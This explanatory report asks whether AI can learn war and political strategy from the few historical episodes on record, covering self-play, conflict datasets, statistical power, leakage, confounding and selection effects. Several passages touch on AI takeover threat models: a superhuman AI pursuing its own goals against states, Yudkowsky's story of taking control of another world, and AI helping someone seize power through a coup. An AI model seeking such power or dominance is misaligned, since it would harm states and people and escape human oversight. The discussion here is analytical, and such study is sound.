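# What people and AI can learn about war and politics from a small historical record

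## Why is learning strategy harder than learning a game?

Strategy is the choice of actions in a contest whose result also depends on what other people do. Generals, party leaders and diplomats all use it, and most of what anyone knows about it comes from studying past wars, crises, coups and elections. Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a similar advantage in conflict between states. Whether they are right depends largely on how the programs became so strong. Many of them practised by playing millions of games against themselves, and nobody can practise war that way.

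In this report, an episode is one run of a strategic contest from the first move to the outcome. A game of Go, a war, a coup attempt and an election are all episodes.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by making actions more likely when good results follow them. The program doesn't need examples of good play, but it has to act, and there must be a way to score the results. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from who wins. Its opponent improves as fast as it does, and it can always generate more games.

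Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the decisions in a record, such as the moves of expert players. It needs no new trials and no information about which decisions led to success.

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then usually trained further on feedback. The first stage is close to imitation learning, since the model learns to continue what people wrote. The later stage, called post-training, often uses reinforcement learning. Such a model has learned a lot about wars from text but has never acted in one.

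### What self-play supplies

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2017, is still the cleanest example of self-play. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it began as a neural network with random settings. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* that estimates who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated look-aheads from the current position, and these yield better move probabilities, π, than the network produces alone. The game runs to its end and the rules determine the winner, *z*, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

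l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the look-ahead produced, and the third keeps the parameters small to stop the network from memorising its games. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

In about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human moves. That network was better at predicting what a human professional would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

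Each of those 4.9 million games started from the same empty board, whatever had gone wrong in the game before. Each ended with an indisputable result, because the program knew the rules perfectly and could use them to score the final position. Mistakes had no real-world consequences. Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the program might try any legal move, even a terrible one. DeepMind's later program MuZero planned its moves without the rules, but it also learned from self-play.

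### An invasion and an election

On 17 April 1961, some 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had given the plan a "fair chance" of success. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2014), a book about how officials handle uncertainty, discusses this estimate. The defeat alone does not prove the estimate wrong, because if "fair" meant 70%, the plan still had a 30% chance of failing. Someone who had thought 70% and 30% equally plausible estimates of the plan's chance of success should, after the defeat, favour 30% by odds of only seven to three.

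The US presidential election of 2000 was decided in Florida, where George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore out of nearly six million. Many small changes could have reversed a margin that narrow, such as a different ballot design in one county, the absence of a minor candidate, or a week of different advertising. Although the result was final, campaign managers could learn very little from it about which of their decisions had mattered.

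The most obvious obstacle is that there are few episodes to learn from. Even 20 closely similar invasions would be a lot. During AlphaGo Zero's training, each new version of the network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%, a threshold meant to avoid rewarding luck. Over 400 games between equal players, the standard deviation of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard deviations above an even split. Over 20 games, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a plan tried 20 times would have to succeed more than 72% of the time to stand out as clearly.

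A Go program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, but no one can rerun a historical episode with a different decision. Kennedy cancelled a second air strike on Castro's airfields, and people have argued ever since over whether it would have saved the Bay of Pigs landing. A longer historical record would contain more invasions, but it wouldn't show how this one would have gone with the strike.

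Episodes also differ in many ways at once. Before the Bay of Pigs, the CIA had backed a small exile force in Guatemala in 1954, and that time the government fell. The two cases differ in terrain, the army's loyalty, the leader's nerve and how well the operation was kept secret, among other things. Ten yes-or-no differences give 1,024 possible combinations, far more than the number of actual cases.

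Finally, the rules of war and politics change, partly because the other side studies the same history. Che Guevara was in Guatemala City in 1954 and concluded that a revolutionary government could not rely on the old army. By 1961 Cuba had replaced its old army. James Johnson, a strategist writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an adversary in war rarely plays by the same rules and often tries to win by changing them or inventing new ones. The rules of Go have stayed the same throughout every program's training. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board.

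### The sceptical argument

Some military writers have applied the lesson of Go directly to command. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes how commanders might come to carry out an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". Much of the sceptical literature responds to hopes of this kind.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, take an economic approach and divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information at hand, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In their example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a machine may forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. Machine learning has made prediction easier,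 which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable because they are used alongside it, just as butter becomes more valuable when bread gets cheaper.

Firms such as Amazon and FedEx have plentiful data and settled goals. Armies have both in some departments, such as logistics and administration, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over much of the work. Automation becomes dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are thin, as in some targeting. Intelligence analysis has plenty of data but requires hard judgments, which suits people and machines working together. Strategy and command require hard judgments with sparse data, so Goldfarb and Lindsay give people the advantage there. They add that an enemy facing a machine that predicts well has good reason to change the problem. They develop the case at greater length in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

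The view still has supporters. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, because adequate data are often unavailable. The US Army War College Press, introducing Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), likewise denies that decision advantage will come from "replacing military judgment with faster computation".

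The argument about judgment applies to an AI used as a tool, which needs someone to tell it how much each outcome is worth. A superhuman AI that pursued its own goals would already value some outcomes over others. The argument about data would still apply to it, but that argument also applies to people, who learn from the same small historical record. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed about 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Even if people are better than a machine at strategy, they may not be good at it.

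Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a more radical objection in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command requires abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling observation to its best explanation, whereas machine learning relies on induction, which is reasoning from many observed cases to a general pattern. In January 1777 George Washington left campfires burning at Trenton and marched his army away in the night. An observer reasoning by induction would conclude from the fires that the army was still there. Guessing the trick requires a hypothesis that the pattern of past fires does not supply. Hunter and Bowen argue that induction cannot replace abduction, so more data or computing power will not make machines capable of command, even at the tactical level. They consider even the slogan "AlphaGo ain't warfare" too mild, because the writers who coined it seem to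 allow machines some tactical sense.

Lord Cornwallis, the British general watching those fires, did not guess the trick either, so the human record at abduction is mixed. The line between the two kinds of inference is also probably less firm than the argument needs. Researchers now test language models directly on abductive problems, and the survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) judges the ability to be at an early stage, which leaves open that it may improve. Models do show the weakness in military tests. *WARBENCH* (2026) put them through 136 scenarios while hiding more and more of the information. Past a certain point their decisions collapsed, and when only troop numbers remained visible, they often just compared the numbers. Given conflicting intelligence reports, they tended to pick one and ignore the contradiction. Hunter and Bowen were writing about narrow systems, and in a note they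 place general AI in science fiction, but the dispute about dominance is about general AI.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far surpass people in many fields, but they question how much this would help with long-range plans. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. Better models help a great deal for some days ahead, but past a certain horizon the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. If politics is like this, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns at the long range where a grand strategist would want to use it. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be worth much more than an AI chief executive.

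They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of large firms had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean. This evidence is suggestive at best. The scores reflect whom companies appoint, and we can't tell from them what a mind well outside the human range would do with the job.

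Barak and Edelman's argument about training is stronger. Suppose a system gets its reward only after a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward is about 60% if there are ten steps and 0.6% if there are a hundred. In a game, the program can reset to an earlier position and try again until something works, which is impossible in the real world. Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning had had very little success outside games and other simple settings. That is now out of date, since developers use it to train language models in programming and mathematics. But those successes came in fields that share Go's advantages, because a program can be run again and a proof can be checked.

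### The case for needing less data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people badly underestimate how much a strong reasoner could learn from a little evidence. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this case through a story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. The flickers encode a picture of about four million bits, roughly the size of a small image file. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. By then physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders are slow and not very bright, and humanity eventually outwits them and takes control of their world.

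From this he argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data, the answer to one yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty perfectly informative bits would be enough to single out one hypothesis among a million.

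The outcome of a war gives much less information than that. Suppose the better of two plans wins 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. If either plan is equally likely to be the better one, a single outcome carries only about 0.03 bits of information about which is which, so it would take more than thirty wars to collect one bit. But this calculation counts only who won. The Bay of Pigs also left behind cables, memoirs, a CIA inquiry and over a thousand captured men who could describe what happened. A strong enough reasoner could interpret all of this using everything else people have written about armies, officials and fear, so the record of war holds more evidence than the number of wars suggests. The humans in the story learn in much the same way when they read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and get more out of the experiments than the aliens had.

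A computational physicist's reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues that the passage about the apple is wrong or at least misleading, because Newton's simpler theory fits three frames just as well. An intelligent observer can come up with both theories but still needs evidence to choose between them. Strategy adds another difficulty, because an opponent who realizes he has been understood can change his behavior. The story also gives its humans half a billion years of thought to the aliens' three days, so they don't win only by inferring a lot from little evidence.

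This disagreement matters a great deal to states. If an AI can learn most of what matters from the existing record, it could enter its first real conflict already better than any general staff, without earlier failures that would have warned anyone. If strategic skill has to come from trial and error, the AI would have to make its mistakes in the open and suffer real losses, against governments that also learn from those mistakes. Those governments would have AI of their own, which is why Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between a long-term planning AI and people with capable AI assistants. They also expect AI to surpass people at hacking and software engineering, and a state can lose to an opponent with ordinary strategy but much better tools.

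## How many wars, coups, crises and elections are there to learn from?

Political scientists have spent decades listing wars, coups, crises and elections. Their lists range from under a hundred cases to a little over a thousand, depending on the kind of event and how the compilers defined it.

The best-known list of wars comes from Correlates of War, a project that David Singer and Melvin Small began in the 1960s. The project's *Inter-State Wars Codebook* (2023) defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants in battle within twelve months. A state counts as a participant only if it lost 100 people or sent 1,000 into active combat (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). The current version of the list, *COW War Data, 1816–2007*, contains 95 wars between states. It ends in 2007, so it does not include Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *A Revised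 Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Reiter, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) would recode more than 30% of the 95, and *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch, 2004) adds wars that the project's definition of a state leaves out.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden uses a much lower threshold, counting any armed conflict that involves a government and causes at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. Uppsala University's *UCDP: Record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports 65 such conflicts active in 2025, the most since the program's records begin in 1946. Thirteen of them reached 1,000 battle deaths, the program's threshold for a war. Eight of the 65 were between states, including Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Iran and Israel. Many of the 65 had been running for a long time, so adding up the yearly totals would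 count the same conflicts repeatedly.

Governments often come close to war without fighting one. International Crisis Behavior, a research project now based at Duke University, defines a state as in crisis when its leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Version 16 of its data covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021 and 1,131 "crisis actors", counting a state once for each crisis it was in. Because the definition depends on what leaders perceive, one government can be in a crisis while its adversary is not. The project's researchers found 109 of these one-sided crises up to 1994.

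The largest list of coups is the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies that were never attempted. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), left out conspiracies, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They therefore count the 1991 Soviet coup, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, as a failure. They began with 2,141 candidate entries from fourteen earlier lists, but many turned out to be duplicates, rebellions, street protests or rumours, and the final list had 457 attempts,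 of which 227 succeeded. Powell and Thyne still update the list online. In August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions.

The United States has held 60 presidential elections, from 1788–89 to 2024. The record of modern campaigning is shorter, with only 23 elections since George Gallup began polling presidential races in 1936.

### Why the lists hold less than they seem to

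These totals overstate how much anyone could learn from these cases. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally relevant cases that would carry as much information as the actual cases. It is usually smaller than the total, and sometimes much smaller.

Some events appear in more than one dataset. Powell and Thyne found 38 events in the Uppsala data, and four in the Correlates of War list of internal wars, that they would call coups, so a researcher who pooled the lists would count those events more than once. Other cases are listed separately but are closely linked. *List of Wars*, a compilation from several databases, has separate entries for the Six-Day War of 1967, the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Much the same armies fought over much the same ground, and Egypt planned the 1973 war with its 1967 defeat in mind. International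 Crisis Behavior identifies 39 protracted conflicts, in which one crisis follows another between the same adversaries. According to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), the 65 conflicts of 2025 took place in just 35 countries.

The cost of such links can be worked out. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, do this for elections. It may seem that each presidential election gives a forecaster 51 tests, one for each state and one for Washington, DC. But a polling error that flatters a candidate in Michigan probably does so in Wisconsin too. Suppose a forecaster predicts N results in each of T elections, that a single prediction has variance σ², and that the errors in any two predictions for the same election have a correlation of ρ. Errors in different elections are independent. Then the variance of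 the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states or counties increases N, which shrinks the left-hand part of the formula. It doesn't change σ²ρ/T, which falls only with more elections. Rearranging the formula shows that N correlated results are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 51 results are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Using the 3,000 or so counties instead would raise that to about five if the correlation stayed the same, but Grimmer and colleagues expect it to rise as the units get smaller.

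The same arithmetic applies to wars and crises. Ten crises between the same two rivals, with a correlation of 0.3 in how they turn out, provide as much information as 2.7 independent crises. Splitting a large war into separate observations also adds little information. Correlates of War also publishes a version of its data in which each pair of opposing states has its own row, so the Second World War fills many rows. These rows are not independent, since they all describe the same war. Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), notes that pairs of states do not generate conflicts independently.

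Which cases count as alike is partly a matter of choice. Correlates of War sorts wars into nine types, including colonial wars, civil wars for control of the central government and wars between communities. Thirty wars moved from one category to another when the project stopped separating a state's core territory from its periphery. Lessons from one type may not apply to another, but a planner who uses only the cases that look most relevant has fewer to learn from. In Powell and Thyne's full list, about 50% of coup attempts succeeded, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Europe alone had 12 attempts, of which four succeeded, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 61%.

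### Telling a good strategy from a mediocre one

Suppose one strategy wins 60% of wars and another wins 50%. A ten-point edge would be very valuable in most competitive fields. How many wars would we need to study to detect it?

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a difference that is really there. The number of cases needed for each strategy is then approximately

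n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the comparison needs about 390 wars with each strategy, or 780 in all. By Clauset's count, a new interstate war has begun every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, 780 wars would take about 1,500 years.

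We can also start from the existing record and calculate how often a strategy would have to win for its advantage to be detectable. The table assumes that each list divides evenly between two strategies, that every case is independent and has a clear winner, and that the weaker strategy wins half the time.

| List | Cases | Win rate the better strategy would need |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections, 1788–2024 | 60 | 82% |
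| Interstate wars, 1816–2007 (Correlates of War) | 95 | 77% |
| Coup attempts, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 457 | 63% |
| Crises, 1918–2021 (International Crisis Behavior) | 512 | 62% |
| Successful and failed coups, 1945–2026 (Cline Center) | 880 | 59% |

Coups offer the best sample for learning which strategies work. In theory, there have been enough of them to detect a ten-point advantage, which is worrying if an AI might help somebody seize power. But this estimate rests on generous assumptions. If links between coups halve the effective sample, the threshold for detection goes back up to 63%, and researchers would still need to know which strategy each group of plotters used. With ten strategies to compare instead of two, there would be fewer than ten interstate wars for each.

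Evidence that falls short of statistical significance can still help a commander choose between two plans. If the 95 wars were independent and split evenly between a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time, the better strategy would have the better record about 84% of the time. If the 95 wars carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, that falls to about 71%. A commander who relied on the record alone would therefore often choose the worse strategy and have no way of noticing.

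### How long it takes to recognise a good forecaster

Presidential elections allow a cleaner version of this test, because the winner is known and forecasters publish their probabilities in advance. Grimmer and colleagues asked how long a skilled forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. To make the problem as easy as they could, they assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, the pundit has no access to the forecast, and each election is independent of the last.

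A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs six elections, or 24 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. At 85% accuracy, it takes 48 years. At 75%, which matches FiveThirtyEight's record of three correct calls in four elections, it takes 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections, or 2,236 years.

It takes more elections to show that one forecaster is better than another than to show that it is better than a coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of American elections on the assumption that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, then checked how long it would take to show that the model was more accurate than its rivals. Distinguishing it from The Economist's forecast took 84 years when they scored the probabilities for individual states, and more than 4,000 years when they scored the average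 error in electoral votes. Real elections would take longer, because the simulation assumes that the electorate never changes.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's forecasts, thinks the comparison with a coin ignores too much information. Gelman's *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) points out that forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner. Forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's popularity correctly predicted that the elections of 1984 and 1996 would not be close. Scoring the forecasts by margin could quickly show that they beat guesswork. Grimmer and colleagues replied that other plausible forecasts would also have looked good in those years, and that a pundit who recognised one-sided elections would be harder to beat than a coin.

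Gelman seems right about the coin. But he agrees with his critics that results alone cannot show which of two serious methods is better, and that comparison matters more for strategy. Forecasts based on polls did better than forecasts based on economic and political fundamentals in 2008 and 2012, and worse in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, their average errors were almost the same, 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. These results give a campaign very little help in choosing between two sensible theories of the electorate.

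### Predicting rare events

Datasets for studying when wars begin can have far more rows than datasets for studying who wins them, because every pair of states in every year can be a separate observation. This gives hundreds of thousands of rows, but almost all of them record two states at peace.

The standard tool for such data is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an event from a characteristic x, such as whether two states share a border:

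P(war) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

The analyst chooses β₀ and β₁ to fit the record as well as possible. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) shows that this method can sharply underestimate the chance of a rare event. In the simplest case, with no characteristics in the model, the estimated log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are too low by about 1/(2k) on average, where k is the number of events. With five wars in the data, the estimated odds are roughly 10% too low. Because this bias depends on the number of wars, adding more years of peace to the data would not reduce it. The bias can get worse when the model includes several characteristics.

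Analysts make a further error when they plug their best estimate into the formula as if it were exact. Say the best estimate gives a 1% chance of war, but the log-odds could just as well be one unit higher or lower. The chance would then be about 2.7% or 0.4%, which average 1.5%, so ignoring the uncertainty makes the risk look a third smaller than it should. King and Zeng's corrections for these problems changed estimated risks by as much as some of the effects scholars had reported as findings. King and Zeng also suggest collecting data on every war but only a small sample of the peaceful cases, and using the effort saved to describe each case better.

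Paul Allison argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that estimates are biased when the number of events is small, whatever share of the data they make up. Two hundred wars among 10,000 observations cause far less trouble than 20 among 1,000, although the proportion is the same. He favours penalised likelihood, a way of fitting the model that limits extreme estimates. Such corrections remove a known bias, but they can't supply the information that more wars would have provided.

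The same shortage also limited more powerful methods. During the 2010s, several papers in leading political science journals reported that machine learning predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, in some cases almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, searched this literature and found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on data held back from training, and shared complete code and data. They reran the analyses and found errors in four papers, the only four that claimed machine learning was superior.

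All four errors were forms of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it would not have when making a real prediction. Historical records of poor and violent countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates. One team filled the gaps in its training and test cases together, so information passed between them. Two other teams reused a dataset with its gaps already filled in. The fourth gave its model variables that were close stand-ins for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage of machine learning disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 points of AUC, which measures how often a model rates a case where war broke out as riskier than one where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

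None of the errors was visible from reading the papers, and small samples make an inflated result harder to catch. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Another paper had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its model scored 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95, or from mediocre to excellent. The models were older statistical learners that worked from tables of numbers, so the result doesn't show how well a language model would do with the written history of the same countries. It does suggest that with so few wars, a more sophisticated way of fitting the same numbers adds little, and that a very high score is a reason to check for leakage.

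### What richer description can and cannot add

Historians can object to this counting because an episode leaves far more evidence than just its result, as the Bay of Pigs did. Gelman makes a mild version of the same point about vote margins.

The objection has force, because one document can be stronger evidence than several outcomes. In the example above, one victory is 1.2 times as likely under the 60% strategy as under the 50% one, so it barely shifts the odds between them. Suppose an archive contains a captured order that is ten times as likely to exist if the strategy worked as its supporters claim. That order counts for as much as about 13 victories in a row. A detailed account can also show that an attack failed because a clerk leaked the plan, in which case we learn little about the plan from the defeat.

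Air accident investigators can learn enough from one crash to change the rules for thousands of aircraft, because the same parts fly in other planes and engineers can test a suspect part until it breaks. Some failures in war can be studied the same way. Radios, fuel supplies and landing craft behave much the same from one campaign to the next, and armies can test them in peacetime. But one president's nerve or one army's loyalty is a poor guide to another's, and is hard to test before a crisis.

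Gathering more detail about each case does not add more cases. Some political scientists have hoped to improve election forecasts by collecting more information about voters and states. Grimmer and colleagues answer that even millions of measurements per voter would not show how those measurements relate to votes in general, because elections differ so much from one another and there have been so few. The reason, which their formula expresses, is that everything observed within a single election or war shares that episode's luck, leaders and circumstances, so a thousand facts about it still leave the uncertainty that only another episode could reduce.

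Extra detail also makes it easier to find patterns that aren't there. If a researcher recorded 1,000 irrelevant facts about each of the 95 interstate wars, about 50 of those facts would be expected to show a link with victory that is statistically significant at the 5% level, purely by chance. A reader who knows a lot about armies and governments would dismiss most of these links as absurd, so general knowledge partly makes up for the small number of wars. Coincidences that fit a sensible theory of war would be much harder to rule out.

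## Can the record show what caused victory?

Some patterns in the record are far too strong to be coincidences but still make bad advice. In a hypothetical army, half of the generals have good intelligence about the enemy. They attack 90% of the time and win 80% of those attacks. The other generals are mostly guessing. They attack 10% of the time and win 20% of those attacks. Out of every 100 generals, 45 well-informed ones attack and 36 win, while five badly informed ones attack and one wins. Attackers therefore win 37 battles out of 50, or 74%.

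A reader of this history might decide that attacking works and order all 100 generals to attack. The 50 well-informed generals would win 40 battles and the other 50 would win 10, so the success rate would be 50%.

This is confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes an action look more or less effective than it is. Good intelligence makes a general more likely to attack and also more likely to win. If *i* stands for the quality of a general's intelligence, the record gives

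P(win | attack) = Σᵢ P(win | attack, i) × P(i | attack)

but the order to attack would produce

P(win | everyone attacks) = Σᵢ P(win | attack, i) × P(i)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. Well-informed generals make up 90% of the attackers but half of all generals. A million more battles would measure the 74% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 50%.

If historians had recorded how good each general's intelligence was, we could calculate the two win rates separately and weight them correctly. Without that information, the record shows only that the order would succeed between 37% and 87% of the time. The 37 victories are certain, but the 50 generals who held back might have lost every battle or won every one. Real commanders also act on rumours, nerve and a feel for the enemy, much of which is never recorded. The average would badly mislead the general with poor intelligence,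 who most needs advice, because his chance of winning is 20%.

### Which disputes become wars

In every war, one government decided to press its claim and another decided not to give way. If the reasons for those choices also affect who wins, the wars in the record are not a fair sample of the wars that could have happened, a problem known as a selection effect.

Suppose there are 100 disputes between a visibly strong state and a visibly weak one. In 90 of them, the weak state has no hidden advantage and would lose a war nine times out of ten. In the other ten, it has a hidden advantage, such as a secret ally, and would win half the time. If all 100 disputes led to war, the strong states would win 86. But if the 90 weak states without a hidden advantage give way, only ten wars take place, and the strong states win five. Visible strength would then appear useless in the record of wars, because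 that record omits the 90 disputes it settled without fighting.

The political scientist James Fearon gave this reasoning its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational states may fail to reach one because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the terms the two sides offer each other already reflect whatever both know, so what turns a crisis into war must be something they did not both know. Researchers may learn to predict which states will have crises, but Gartzke expected them to do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

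An example that Gartzke adapted from Fearon shows how this works. Two states, A and B, dispute $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and fighting costs A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which we assume is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. A makes one demand, which B can accept or reject by going to war. A bigger demand gets A more money if B accepts, but it also makes war more likely. A does best on average by demanding $65. B then fights if its cost is below $15, because war is worth more to it than the $35 it would keep by accepting. That happens 30% of the time.

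If A is visibly stronger, with a 75% chance of winning, then by the same calculation A demands $90, and the chance of war is still 30%. A's extra strength gets it $25 more in every settlement, but its demands succeed 70% of the time in both cases. A researcher who recorded only whether demands succeeded would conclude that strength made no difference.

In Gartzke's own version of the game, war and peace were equally likely. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) reported a mistake in that proof, and correcting it seemed to make large samples less helpful for testing such theories than Gartzke had thought. The argument also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If leaders are systematically overconfident, as the national security officials in the first section were, an outsider who knew the pattern of their overconfidence could predict some wars the participants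 did not expect.

The way cases are selected can even reverse a relationship in the data. In the late 1980s, two pairs of scholars studied how often a state's threat to defend an ally or client stops an attack during a crisis. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 58 such crises, with 34 successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same list and accepted only ten cases, with at most two successes. The two pairs agreed on the definition but disagreed about how much evidence it takes to show that one side meant to attack and the other meant to resist.

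In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) explains the gap differently. A government that expects firm resistance usually doesn't start a crisis. One that starts a crisis anyway tends to want its prize badly, so even a credible threat may not stop it. Lebow and Stein excluded cases in which the threats were not very credible, which left the cases in which deterrence was most likely to fail. Someone who learned only from their ten crises might conclude that credible threats don't work, although such threats may have prevented many other crises, which therefore aren't among the ten.

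### Do democracies win more wars?

In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won a larger share of their wars since 1815 than other states had. Their main explanation is a selection effect. Reiter argues in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (2010) that an elected leader who starts a war and loses it is likely to lose office, whereas a dictator can use repression to stay in power. Elected leaders should therefore start wars only when they are very confident of winning. Reiter and Stam also think these leaders judge their chances better, because they have a free press and officers who can bring them bad news.

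Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data and included the draws they had left out of their main analysis. They had also classed every state as either an initiator or a target, and Downes added a third class for states that joined a war already under way. Democracies still won somewhat more often in all three classes, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

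The draws matter because the theory predicts that a leader who avoids wars that might end in defeat should also avoid a long and bloody stalemate. Vietnam was one of the missing draws. By Downes's account, Lyndon Johnson's top officials knew in 1965 that escalation would lead to such a stalemate. Downes argues that Johnson went ahead partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and wreck his domestic programme, so electoral pressure pushed him towards a war he doubted he could win.

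Reiter and Stam answered that Downes had lumped all non-democracies together. They argued that democracies do best, dictatorships come second and regimes in between do worst. Downes replied in Ball, Reiter and colleagues' *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (2011) that this curved relationship explained the results no better than a straight line, even in the original data. Reiter also defended the way the data record who won, which is usually decided by which side came closer to its military goals. Some critics would instead judge victory by whether the war left a state better off in the long run, which would turn some of Israel's victories into draws. Reiter points out that the same rule would turn Germany's conquests of Poland and France into defeats, so using it might not hurt democracies' overall record.

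Downes seems right to include draws, given what the theory claims. But losing statistical significance doesn't show that there is no effect, especially with so few interstate wars. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) notes that democracies seem less likely to win the longer a war lasts, and considers explanations for this pattern other than selection.

The dispute also matters for what a government should do. If Reiter and Stam are right, democracies win largely because they avoid wars they would probably lose. A country that became more democratic in the middle of a war would gain little from this, because it would already be fighting.

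### Does a larger nuclear arsenal win crises?

There have been even fewer nuclear crises. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) argued that the state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run more risk in a crisis and is more likely to get its way. Kroenig's data supported this. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, looked at more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded.

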